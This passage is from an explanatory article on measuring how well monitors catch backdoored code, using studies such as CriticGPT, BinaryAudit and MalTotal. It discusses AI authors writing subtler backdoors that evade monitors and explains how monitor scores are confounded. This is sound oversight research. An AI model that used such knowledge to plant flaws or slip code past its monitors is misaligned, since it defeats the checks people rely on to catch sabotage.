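| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% |

GPT-5.2 looks worst here, yet it had the highest F1 of the seven models on the 1,000 pairs (0.67). A model that flagged every function would get the same score. *MiST* (2026) reports the share of correct pairs instead of ordinary accuracy because a model can also raise its accuracy by favoring one answer.

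Random guessing can also score well on the share of correct pairs. A model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p) and reverses it with the same probability. With p = 0.5, it gets 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. They therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones, so that a guesser scores zero on average. By this measure, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points on the 1,000 pairs and the much smaller Qwen3-8B just under 10, although Qwen3-8B got more pairs right. For 37 of the 68 models, the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

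The best published result on PrimeVul's pairs is far higher. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite 64% for the system in *Security Is Relative* (2026), in which several small models work together and first write a description of how the code should behave. The score therefore depends heavily on the method, and a low score for one model with one prompt doesn't show that the pairs can't be told apart.

The natural measure for pairs is how often the backdoored version gets a higher suspicion score than its own honest version. This rate can be high even when the two groups' scores overlap heavily. Suppose honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, because some tasks look more suspicious than others, and each backdoor adds exactly 0.3 to its program's score. Every backdoored program then outscores its partner, but the AUC is only Φ(0.3/√2) ≈ 0.58, and a threshold with a 1% false-alarm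 rate catches about 2% of backdoors. The paired comparison shows that the monitor responds to the flaw, but a test should also report the AUC and the catch rate, which show whether the monitor could find the flaw in code that has no honest version to compare against.

### Keep the author and the style the same

Code written by different models, or by a model and a human, is easy to tell apart. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) cites a detector that distinguished ChatGPT's code from human code with an F1 of about 0.95. It also notes that length and complexity alone can separate a small model's code from that of a GPT-4-class model. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports that an earlier classifier was 94.5% accurate at identifying which of five leading models had written a piece of C code.

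If people wrote the honest programs and a model wrote the backdoored ones, a monitor trained on them can learn to recognise the author. Its scores for the two groups then move apart, so it appears to detect backdoors. An untrained monitor may instead find the honest programs more suspicious, because models tend to underrate correct code that people wrote.

Small differences in style can also affect a model's verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested model judges on programs in five languages that behaved identically but differed in details such as variable names and comments. All the judges changed some of their verdicts, and larger models were not consistently less affected. The safest approach is to have the same person or model write both the honest and backdoored versions under the same instructions about naming and comments, then run both through the same automatic formatter.

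Length is harder to equalise. Repairs usually add a check, so the repaired function is longer than the vulnerable one in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs. Someone who always picked the shorter function as the vulnerable one would be right that often without reading any code.

This complicates one of their more interesting results. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a function. For six small open models, the probe picked the vulnerable function in 81–82% of pairs. The models' written verdicts were correct for 50–57%, counting ties as half, and the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no" did no better than chance. The internal numbers seemed to contain information that the models' answers didn't reflect.

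To test whether the probe was only measuring length, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at the 564 pairs whose two versions differed in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe was still right 78% of the time, while a classifier based on word counts fell to 64%. But on the 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the median probe was right only 55% of the time. It had mostly learned to recognise the code that repairs add, not the flaws themselves.

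A set of backdoors could have the opposite bias if someone made each backdoored program by adding code to an honest one. One remedy is to edit the honest version too, with a harmless change of similar size, so that both versions have been through the same process. Reporting results separately for pairs of nearly equal length also helps.

### Confirm each flaw by running the code

A program belongs in the backdoored group only if it does something wrong. To confirm this, the tester runs the honest and backdoored versions on the input meant to trigger the backdoor. Only the backdoored version should give a wrong result, and both should pass the ordinary tests.

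The program's specification must also permit the triggering input. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a test that includes 0 although the problem limits inputs to numbers from 1 to 10¹⁸, so failing on 0 doesn't make a program incorrect.

Such mistakes are common. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked 1.18 million test inputs in CodeContests, a large collection of programming-contest problems, and found that only 67.1% met their problem's constraints. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems studied, the tests rejected at least 90% of correct solutions. The causes were invalid inputs and tests that accepted only one answer to problems with several right ones.

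The usual safeguard is a validator, a short program that checks an input against every rule in the problem. As *AutoCode* (2025) explains, this prevents correct programs from failing on malformed data. Wang, Liu and colleagues had a language model write the validators and tested each one on the sample inputs in the problem statement. This test catches validators that reject valid inputs, but not those that omit a rule the model overlooked. *CodeHacker* (2026) later published corrections to two faulty validators from their collection. Someone should therefore check at least a sample of the triggering inputs by hand.

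When a test consists of isolated functions, the permitted inputs are hard to determine. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular collections. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing them along with the fixes and vulnerability reports. They judged only 151 to be vulnerable: 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

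They could not have recognised any of those 151 as vulnerable from the function alone. One function, for instance, divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. It crashes if that number is zero, but the surrounding code may already rule zero out. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and could invent surrounding code that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

PrimeVul's pairs are also single functions, so some of the low scores on them probably reflect questions that nobody could answer with confidence. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that no one has measured how well people do on their pairs. A test of backdoor monitors can avoid the problem by using complete programs with a written specification, so that the monitor has everything it needs to decide whether the behaviour is wrong. (Missing context can also cause misses in real use, which is a separate matter.)

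### What wrong labels do to the catch rate

Suppose someone skips this check, and a fifth of the "backdoored" programs are in fact harmless. The monitor catches 70% of real backdoors at a false-alarm rate of 2%. If it treats the harmless programs like any other honest ones, it flags 2% of them, so the measured catch rate is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 2% = 56.4%

Suppose 20% of the programs labeled as backdoored are actually harmless, and the monitor has a 2% false-alarm rate. A monitor that misses 30% of real backdoors would then appear to miss 44%, and one that catches every real backdoor would appear to catch only 80.4%. The measured AUC also falls, because a harmless program outscores a random honest one only half the time. A true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82.

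If e is the share of harmless programs in the backdoored group, M the measured catch rate and α the false-alarm rate, the true catch rate is

C = (M − eα) / (1 − e)

This correction is only as accurate as the estimate of e. If someone checks 50 of the "backdoored" programs and finds 10 harmless, the true share of harmless programs could be from about 11% to 33%. With a measured catch rate of 56.4%, the true catch rate would be between 63% and 83%. Running every program is better than correcting for errors afterwards.

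The correction also assumes that harmless programs score like honest ones. Some of them may contain a failed attempt at a backdoor, which a monitor could reasonably flag as suspicious. If it flagged 30% of the harmless programs, the measured catch rate would be 62%.

Backdoored programs mislabeled as honest distort the measured false-alarm rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose 1% of the programs labeled honest are backdoored, and a strict threshold catches half of all backdoors with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The measured false-alarm rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%, six times the true rate. A tester who raised the threshold to lower that figure would needlessly miss more backdoors. When a false alarm is surprising, the program is worth reading before the alarm is counted as the monitor's error.

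### Keep honest programs that contain ordinary mistakes

The honest group should include programs with accidental bugs as well as programs known to be correct, because real code contains such bugs and a monitor may give high scores to anything that looks broken.

Suppose a monitor flags 70% of backdoored programs, 70% of honest programs with a subtle bug and 2% of honest programs without one. It cannot tell a deliberate flaw from an accidental one. In a test with only correct honest programs, its false-alarm rate is 2%, which looks excellent. If 30% of the honest programs contain subtle bugs, the rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 70% = 22.4%. Leaving out the buggy programs removes the upper part of the honest group's score distribution, where it overlaps most with the backdoored group's.

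A share of 30% is close to what Ma and colleagues found among fixes that had passed every hidden test.

The best source of honest mistakes is the author's own failed attempts. When a model writes the test programs, the tester can ask it for many honest solutions and keep some that pass the ordinary tests but fail on a rarer valid input. These programs differ from the backdoored ones only in intent. For human-written programs, CodeContests contains tens of millions of contest submissions labelled correct or incorrect, but many of the incorrect ones may fail on simple inputs, which would make them too easy to tell from a backdoor.

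The right share of buggy programs depends on the code the monitor will eventually read, so it helps to report separate false-alarm rates for correct and buggy honest programs. Others can then weight the two rates to match their own code.

### Split the data by problem

Anyone who trains a monitor, chooses a prompt or sets a threshold needs separate programs for the final test. If the honest version of a program is in the training set and another version is in the test set, a trained monitor can remember the honest one and give a high score to anything that differs from it. The scores of honest and backdoored programs then overlap less in the test than they would on new code, where the monitor has no earlier version to compare against.

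Every version of a solution to one problem should therefore stay on the same side of the split. Vulnerability researchers follow similar rules. Ding and colleagues kept all functions from one commit (a single saved change to a project) together, because programmers often fix the same flaw in several places at once. *Reva* (2026), a paper on a newer vulnerability detector, did the same when dividing its training data, and its final test used functions that were not used in development. Cichoń and Dmitruk divided the data for their probes by project, which is stricter.

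Splitting by problem doesn't help if the monitor's original training data included the programs. Four of the five published sets that Cichoń and Dmitruk used were public before any of the models they tested came out, so some models may have been trained on the repairs. New, unpublished problems are the safest choice.

Related programs also make a test less informative than its size suggests. The standard errors in the previous section assume that every program is independent. Suppose a test has 100 honest programs, but they are five solutions to each of 20 problems, and the correlation between scores for the same problem is 0.5. For estimating an average score, the effective number of programs is

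100 / [1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5] ≈ 33

The simplest way to get valid confidence intervals is to resample whole problems at random, recalculate the AUC each time and see how much it varies. One solution to each of 100 problems would be more informative than five solutions to each of 20.

### Report simple baselines beside every monitor

Even if the tester is careful, the honest and backdoored programs may differ in unwanted ways. A simple baseline, such as a classifier given only each program's length, can reveal these differences.

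Risse and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier only on how many times each word appeared in a function. It had no information about word order, so it could not determine what the code did. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Collection | F1, best published model | F1, word counts only |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

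On BigVul and Devign, a classifier based on word counts scored nearly as well as the best models, so a high score on either collection is weak evidence that a model can find vulnerabilities. Word counts were much less useful on DiverseVul, although it might still contain other shortcuts.

Even with PrimeVul's cleaner labels, simple code measurements predicted vulnerabilities almost as well as a trained language model. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) described each function with 23 such measurements, including the number of loops and the depth of nesting. A classifier that used only these reached an F1 of 20.3% on PrimeVul, while the best language model they had trained for the task, UniXcoder, reached 20.7%. A classifier that used only the number of local variables reached more than 90% of the score obtained with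 all 23 measurements.

A model can tie with a baseline without using the same shortcut, so Weissberg and colleagues took earlier and later versions of the same functions from their projects' histories and compared the change in the 23 measurements with the change in each model's prediction. The measurements explained 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's changes but almost none for two much larger models. Those two models did no better at the task and may have relied on shortcuts that the measurements didn't capture.

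Weissberg and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without training it on PrimeVul, and it scored 5.3%, barely above the 4.4% for random guessing. A prompted monitor is less exposed to such shortcuts than a trained one because it isn't trained on the labels and so can't learn the quirks of a particular collection. But its existing biases about length and style can still happen to match the labels.

Useful baselines for backdoor detection include program length, the number of local variables and a word-count classifier. Testers should run them on the same split as the monitor and report the same measures. If the honest and backdoored programs are well matched, each baseline should have an AUC near 0.5 and catch about 1% of backdoors at a 1% false-alarm rate. If length alone gives an AUC of 0.70, a monitor's AUC of 0.75 is little evidence that it can detect backdoors, and the tester should match the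 programs again before drawing conclusions about the monitor.

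## How catch rates change with the strength of the monitor

To find out how much a stronger monitor helps, a tester should give every monitor the same programs. Otherwise one monitor may look better only because its programs were easier. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that the choice of programs mattered nearly as much as the choice of monitor. The share of correct pairs varied by 7 to 18 percentage points across seven models, depending on the set of pairs, and by 5 to 16 points across six sets, depending on the model.

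Monitors tested on the same programs each need their own threshold, because some models give harsher scores than others. When Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, had models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score more harshly than Claude Sonnet and Opus. A fair comparison of catch rates therefore sets each threshold so that every monitor flags the same share of honest programs, say 1%. Comparing whole ROC curves is better still, because two curves can cross, so the monitor that catches more backdoors at 1% may catch fewer at another rate.

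Testing every monitor on the same backdoored programs also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a strong monitor catches 60 of 100 backdoors and a weak one catches 50. If the strong monitor catches everything the weak one does, they disagree on ten programs, and the strong monitor is right about all ten. Two equally good monitors would produce such a one-sided result only 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.2% of the time. But the strong monitor might instead catch 30 backdoors that the weak one misses, and miss 20 that the weak one catches. The totals would be the same, but two equally good monitors would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time. Anyone who publishes catch rates for several monitors should therefore include the results for each program.

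### OpenAI's tampering test

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, and that size improved their criticism more than their summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied how model size affects the ability to find deliberate flaws in code.

The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers, who reported a median of five years' Python experience, explained each bug as if they had caught it in code review. This gave the researchers a record of what was wrong with each program. The bugs were deliberate, as backdoors are, but the programmers didn't have to get them past a set of tests.

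McAleese and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to tell tampered code from good code. The models' pre-training compute (the computation spent on the first stage of training) ranged from about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's up to the full amount. The researchers added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data to make the models as accurate as possible. Small models still performed poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with size.

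OpenAI measured balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of good programs that the model clears. Guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy can rise smoothly while the catch rate at a strict threshold rises much less evenly. In the bell-curve model, a threshold halfway between the two means gives a balanced accuracy of Φ(d′/2), from which we can calculate the other measures. The accuracies in the table are illustrative, not OpenAI's results.

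| Balanced accuracy | d′ | AUC | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.77 | 10% |
| 80% | 1.68 | 0.88 | 26% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 0.96 | 59% |

Raising a monitor's accuracy from 60% to 70% adds 7 percentage points to its catch rate at 1% false alarms, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 33. Successive monitors could therefore improve steadily in accuracy but remain nearly useless at a strict threshold, then become useful fairly quickly.

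The small models' difficulty is also some evidence against shortcuts in the data. People had edited code that a model wrote, and the style of the edits might have made them recognizable. The small models would probably have learned a simple clue like this too, but a less obvious one could still have helped the largest models.

The way the programmers chose their bugs may have introduced another bias. McAleese and colleagues asked them to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. It also makes a test harder for the model used as the filter. Suppose a monitor always catches half of the bugs and catches the other half in 50% of attempts, for a catch rate of 75%. The filter removes every bug of the first kind and keeps seven eighths of the second, so the monitor's catch rate on the remaining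 bugs is 50%. Another monitor with the same overall skill but different weaknesses might still catch 75%. ChatGPT was the filter for much of OpenAI's training data and an early CriticGPT for much of the rest, so a comparison of the two on bugs collected this way could be biased against either, and it would be safest to filter with a model that isn't in the comparison.

### What critic training was worth

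CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Human raters compared several reviews of the same program, and the training rewarded the qualities they preferred. Most of the programs contained inserted bugs. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unmodified code did far worse, probably because raters agreed less about which review was better when they had no known bug to check against.

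In the main test, a model reviewed a program with an inserted bug, and raters judged whether the review pointed it out. Larger models missed fewer bugs, with or without critic training. At a given size, models trained as critics missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT-style models. McAleese and colleagues extended the trend to estimate that an ordinary model would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. They call this estimate naive, since it assumes the trend continues beyond the largest model they tested.

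The models in the experiment spanned a factor of about 10,000, so the factor of 30 from critic training is more than a third of the range on a logarithmic scale. Extra training effort can't explain this benefit, because OpenAI used less compute to fine-tune CriticGPT than to fine-tune ChatGPT.

The estimate applies only to inserted bugs, which made up most of the training data. McAleese and colleagues also tested natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own and a person had already noticed. On these, the critic could be less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. But it caught more natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT trained for about as long. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to natural bugs, but the factor of 30 may not apply to them.

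### Catching more by claiming more

Every program in the main test contained an inserted bug, so the test could not measure an ordinary false-alarm rate to compare with the miss rates. The nearest equivalent is how often a review contains an invented problem or a trivial complaint. Throughout the project, reviews that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented more problems also caught more real ones.

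ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who took a median of 50 minutes per program and could run the code and consult manuals. But the human reviews were shorter. In the training data, reviews of tampered code averaged 126 tokens when written by people and 310 when written by models. McAleese and colleagues think short reviews were the main reason people caught fewer bugs, ahead of unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. People also reported far fewer problems that didn't exist. They were in effect using a stricter threshold, and the results don't show how many bugs they would have caught if they had listed every doubt.

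The trained critic's advantage over ChatGPT is harder to dismiss in this way, because it missed fewer inserted bugs while also making fewer spurious claims. It was therefore better at telling real problems from imaginary ones, at least for bugs like those in its training.

OpenAI also built a way to adjust the trade-off without retraining the model. The software generates 28 candidate reviews of a program and scores each with a model trained to predict human ratings. It then adds a bonus for every passage that the review criticises. A larger bonus favours longer reviews, which catch more bugs but contain more spurious claims. Across four settings of the bonus, the average review criticised between two and five passages. Changing the bonus works like moving a threshold, so plotting the results for all four settings gives a curve similar to a ROC curve, which can be used to compare two critics.

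People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. A more capable model can also catch more bugs and invent fewer, as GPT-5.1-Codex did compared with GPT-5 in OpenAI's later code reviewer.

### A low score from a model that can find the flaw

McAleese and colleagues used both classifiers and critics to judge whether programs were flawed. In the tenth of programs on which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This suggests that the two methods rely on at least partly different abilities, because programs that fooled the classifier should otherwise have fooled the critics too.

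In many of these cases, the classifier's score was a poor guide to what a related model could find by writing a review. A tester who measures only one type of output may conclude that a monitor is too weak when the problem is the type of output. A monitor that writes a good review may also fail to give a usable score.

Large, trained critics still didn't help with every task. In another experiment, people had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem was correct, without running either. Reviews from an early critic the size of GPT-4 did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic reviewed each solution only once. They didn't test how much extra reviews would have helped. Judging such a solution may take nearly as much ability as writing it.

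### Backdoors in compiled programs

CriticGPT read short pieces of code, whereas in BinaryAudit, a test by the software company Quesma, AI agents look for backdoors in whole compiled programs. Compilation turns source code into machine instructions and discards most of the names that help a reader. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe adding backdoors to open-source network software and giving each agent the compiled program along with standard tools for taking it apart. In most tasks, the agent has to decide whether the program contains a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that contains it. The researchers say the backdoors were not very sophisticated and that a skilled person could find them relatively easily.

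The benchmark has 33 tasks, including programs with no backdoor and tests of tool use. The table shows the three best results for which the rankings in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* included some information about false alarms as of late November 2026.

| Model | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | at least 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
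| GPT-5.2-Codex, extra-high reasoning effort | 46% | 0% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 is an inference. Quesma lists the models with the best combinations of detection and false-alarm rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 both found 49% of the backdoors, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro is on the list, so Opus 4.6 can't have had a lower false-alarm rate.

Further down the rankings, Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21%, Claude Haiku 4.5 11% and GPT-5 2%. Across all the models that Grabowski and colleagues tested, agents reported a nonexistent problem in 28% of attempts on clean programs. The researchers think that a practical malware detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. The ranking covers 26 models, none newer than GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show how well the latest models do.

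### When a higher catch rate only means more flags

By detection rate alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.2-Codex by three points. A simple calculation shows why this doesn't make it the better monitor. Suppose someone took GPT-5.2-Codex's verdicts and also flagged, at random, 17% of the programs it had cleared. Its false-alarm rate would rise from 0% to 17%, the same as Gemini's. Its catch rate would rise to

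46% + 0.17 × 54% ≈ 55%

GPT-5.2-Codex would now appear to catch more backdoors than Gemini, but the extra catches would be due to chance. If one monitor can match another's catch rate at the same false-alarm rate by flagging at random in this way, the other monitor's higher catch rate isn't evidence of greater skill.

BinaryAudit is harder to compare because an agent also has to name the right function. A random flag would fail that requirement, so the 55% assumes a looser rule that only requires flagging the program. Gemini's rate might also be higher than 49% under that rule, since it would get credit for programs in which it suspected the wrong function. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether Gemini or random flagging would do better as a simple alarm. Anyone planning to have a person investigate every flagged program should ask for the catch rate under both rules, since a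 flag that names the wrong function would still bring the program to that person's attention.

The small number of tasks also makes the results uncertain. Fewer than 33 tasks contain a backdoor, so if they are treated as a sample of possible backdoors, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of at least 9 percentage points, much larger than a gap of three points. The false-alarm rate of 0% is uncertain too, because even if all 33 tasks had been clean programs, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 9%. Running each task several times reduces the randomness in an agent's behaviour but adds no new programs.

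Some tests combine the catch rate and the false-positive rate into one number. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) ran three open models over 224 files and subtracted each model's false-positive rate from its catch rate (also called recall). All three models flagged a lot of harmless code, often mistaking an ordinary way of loading settings for a leaked password. The subtraction removes the reward for indiscriminate flagging, because a monitor that flags everything scores zero. By this measure, GPT-5.2-Codex scores 46 points on BinaryAudit and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 32.

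Subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate can hide a large difference between monitors when backdoors are rare. A monitor that catches 70% of backdoors and falsely flags 30% of clean programs scores 40 points, and so does one that catches 40% with no false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 programs are backdoored, the first monitor flags about 3,000 programs, 7 of them backdoored, while the second flags only 4, all backdoored.

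### An obvious backdoor and an imaginary one

Grabowski and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function containing the backdoor and saw that it ran system commands. It decided this was probably a legitimate feature of the software and moved on to other functions without checking where the commands came from. Checking would have revealed the backdoor, because the commands came from outside over the network.

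In another case, Gemini 3 Pro reported a confirmed backdoor in the way a server handled one of its settings, and described how the program would execute the setting as a command. In the source code, the program only read the setting as a number and never executed it.

Grabowski and colleagues also saw agents spend all their effort on harmless libraries while the backdoor was elsewhere in the program. An agent has to choose which of hundreds or thousands of functions to examine before it can judge any of them. A low detection rate on BinaryAudit may therefore reflect poor searching more than poor judgement of the code. The few tasks that showed three programs and asked only which ones were backdoored were no easier. Agents didn't have to give an address in these tasks, but they still had to search the code.

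### Malicious packages and the choice of model

The choice of model matters much less in some settings. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for malicious code in software that developers share publicly. The system first finds calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or send data over a network. It then collects the code connected to those calls and asks a language model whether the extract is malicious. The malicious samples included spyware and hidden cryptocurrency miners as well as backdoors.

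Zhao and colleagues swapped five models into this system and measured precision (the share of flagged samples that really are malicious) and catch rate. For Go, Java and PHP, they chose equal numbers of malicious and benign repositories. This makes it possible to estimate the false-alarm rate α, because with equal groups

Precision = C / (C + α), so α = C × (1 − precision) / precision

The table averages the results for the three languages.

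| Model | Catch rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 88% | 5% |

All five catch rates are within three points of each other, although GPT-3.5 Turbo is years older than Gemini 3 Pro and much less capable. Gemini 3 Pro raised several times as many false alarms as the other models, but its catch rate was barely higher. Flagging a random 15% of the repositories that DeepSeek-V3 cleared would give a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.

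One explanation is that the malicious behaviour was obvious. A program that steals passwords or mines cryptocurrency does things that most legitimate programs never do, so even an old model can recognise it. A backdoor that produces a wrong answer on one input may contain only ordinary operations, and the monitor then has to work out that they give the wrong result.

Overt malice can't be the whole explanation, though. The backdoors in BinaryAudit were also fairly obvious, and the share that models found ranged from 2% to 49%. A further difference is that MalTotal does much of the searching before the model sees anything. In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 250 malicious samples in different forms. When it received whole repositories, a quarter of them were too long for it to read, and it missed 4.1% of the rest. When it received short extracts that people had chosen by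 hand, it could read all of them and missed 0.5%. The difference was largest for JavaScript, at 16.3% against 2.0%. (The pilot contained no benign samples, so these figures alone don't show that the model could tell the two kinds apart.)

The full system chooses its extracts automatically. Zhao and colleagues also tried giving DeepSeek-V3 whole suspicious files, one at a time. The catch rate fell by 2 to 6 points, depending on the language, but stayed at 84% or higher. The model could therefore find most of the malicious code even among irrelevant lines, which supports the idea that the malice was easy to recognise. But the system had already picked out the suspicious files, about a sixth of the total in one large sample. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare an old and a new model on complete repositories and then on extracts from the same repositories. That comparison would show how much each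 explanation contributes.

The models may also have seen some of the malicious packages during training. Zhao and colleagues tested for this using packages released after DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. F1 fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 3.9 to 4.7 points for GPT-4o, which is too little to explain the high scores. A more serious concern is that the benign Go, Java and PHP repositories were popular projects, which may differ from malware in many ways besides not being malicious.

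False alarms mattered more when Zhao and colleagues scanned about 120,000 repositories that showed signs of artificial popularity. The system flagged 1,553. Two security researchers reviewed these and judged 502 to be false alarms, many of them legitimate tools for remote administration or system monitoring. Another 487 were openly described as material for security testing or research. The remaining 564 were malicious repositories that nobody had reported before. The false alarms were only about 0.4% of the repositories scanned, but about a third of those flagged.

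### Size, reasoning effort and training

In OpenAI's experiments, size predicted skill well because the models belonged to one family and were trained similarly. Models from different developers also differ in their data and training methods. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that detection skill varied widely among 24 open models and that size did not reliably predict it. When choosing a small monitor, it is therefore better to test several than to pick the largest that fits the budget.

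The amount of reasoning can matter as much as the choice of model. In BinaryAudit, GPT-5.4 found 2% of the backdoors at its default setting, 14% at high reasoning effort and 18% at extra-high effort. GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% at its default setting and 46% at extra-high effort, well above the newer GPT-5.4 at the same effort. A catch rate for GPT-5.2-Codex is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting.

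Apollo Research found that extra reasoning substantially improved small and medium-sized judges but did not help the most capable ones. BinaryAudit's results seem to conflict with this, since GPT-5.4 was a leading model and benefited a great deal. But Apollo Research's judges scored a finished record of a session against written criteria, while BinaryAudit's agents had to investigate a large program and choose each step. A capable model may not need long reasoning to judge a record it is given, but may still need it to search a large program.

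Another option is to train a small monitor for the task, as with CriticGPT. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, trained an open model to find bugs that a change introduces into existing code. Before training, its F1 score was 0.09 below that of Claude Opus 4.6 on test cases from the same source as the training data. After training, it matched Opus on those cases and ran about ten times as fast. On bugs from the company's own code, which the training data did not include, training narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29. Testing only on the first set would have made the small model look as good as the large one.

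The training also changed how readily the model flagged code. Early versions aimed for a high F1 and reported bugs in many harmless changes. Feng and colleagues switched to a measure called F₀.₅, which gives precision more weight than the catch rate:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × C / (0.25 × P + C)

A monitor with 80% precision and a 40% catch rate has the same F1 score, 0.53, as one with 40% precision and an 80% catch rate. Their F₀.₅ scores are 0.67 and 0.44, so training on F₀.₅ favours the first monitor, which raises fewer false alarms but catches half as many bugs.

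Some of the false alarms had a simpler cause. The model had no efficient way to look up how another part of the code defined a variable, so it kept reporting bugs that the definition would have ruled out. Feng and colleagues gave it tools for finding definitions and references, then retrained it with them. Such tools are part of a monitor's strength, so anyone comparing two models should either give both the same tools or report which tools each had.

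## How catch rates change with the strength of the code's author

The previous section compared different monitors on the same programs. The reverse test keeps one monitor and varies the author to see how the catch rate changes as the capability gap widens, which is how much more capable the author is than the monitor.

Most people would expect detection to get worse as the code's author becomes more capable relative to the monitor. Worse detection could mean that the monitor misses a larger share of the flaws, which worsens its ROC curve, or only that a more capable author produces more flaws for it to miss, which leaves the curve unchanged.

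Each author writes different programs, so the closest comparison between authors uses the same problems and instructions for all of them and includes honest programs from each. If a monitor catches fewer of a stronger author's backdoors, the backdoors may be subtler, or the monitor may give lower suspicion scores to everything that author writes. Measuring the false-alarm rate separately for each author helps distinguish these explanations. The catch rate is worth calculating twice, once with a single threshold for all authors, as a monitor would normally run, and once with each author's threshold set to flag the same share of that author's honest programs.

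### Working flaws and missed flaws

A flaw gets through only if the author makes one that works and the monitor then misses it:

P(undetected working flaw) = P(flaw works) × P(missed, given that it works)

Here are some invented numbers.

| Author | Attempts that work | Working flaws missed | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Stronger, no subtler | 50% | 40% | 20% |
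| Stronger and subtler | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Five times as many flaws get past the monitor in the second row as in the first, although the monitor is equally good at catching a working flaw in both. The flaws become subtler only in the third row, and that accounts for much less of the increase. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the stronger author had learned to fool the monitor.

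If a tester leaves failed attempts among the backdoored programs, the measured catch rate depends on how often the author succeeds as well as how well the monitor catches working backdoors. The resulting error can go either way. Suppose 10% of the weak author's attempts and 50% of the stronger author's attempts work, and the monitor flags 60% of working backdoors from both. If failed attempts look like honest code and it flags 5% of them, its measured catch rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% ≈ 11% for the weak author and 33% for the stronger one. If failed attempts are clumsy and it flags 90% of them, the rates are 87% and 75%. The monitor would seem to do far better against the stronger author in the first case and worse in the second, even though it catches working backdoors from both equally well. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) reports an experiment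 in which much of an apparent gap between older and newer authors disappeared after invalid examples were removed.

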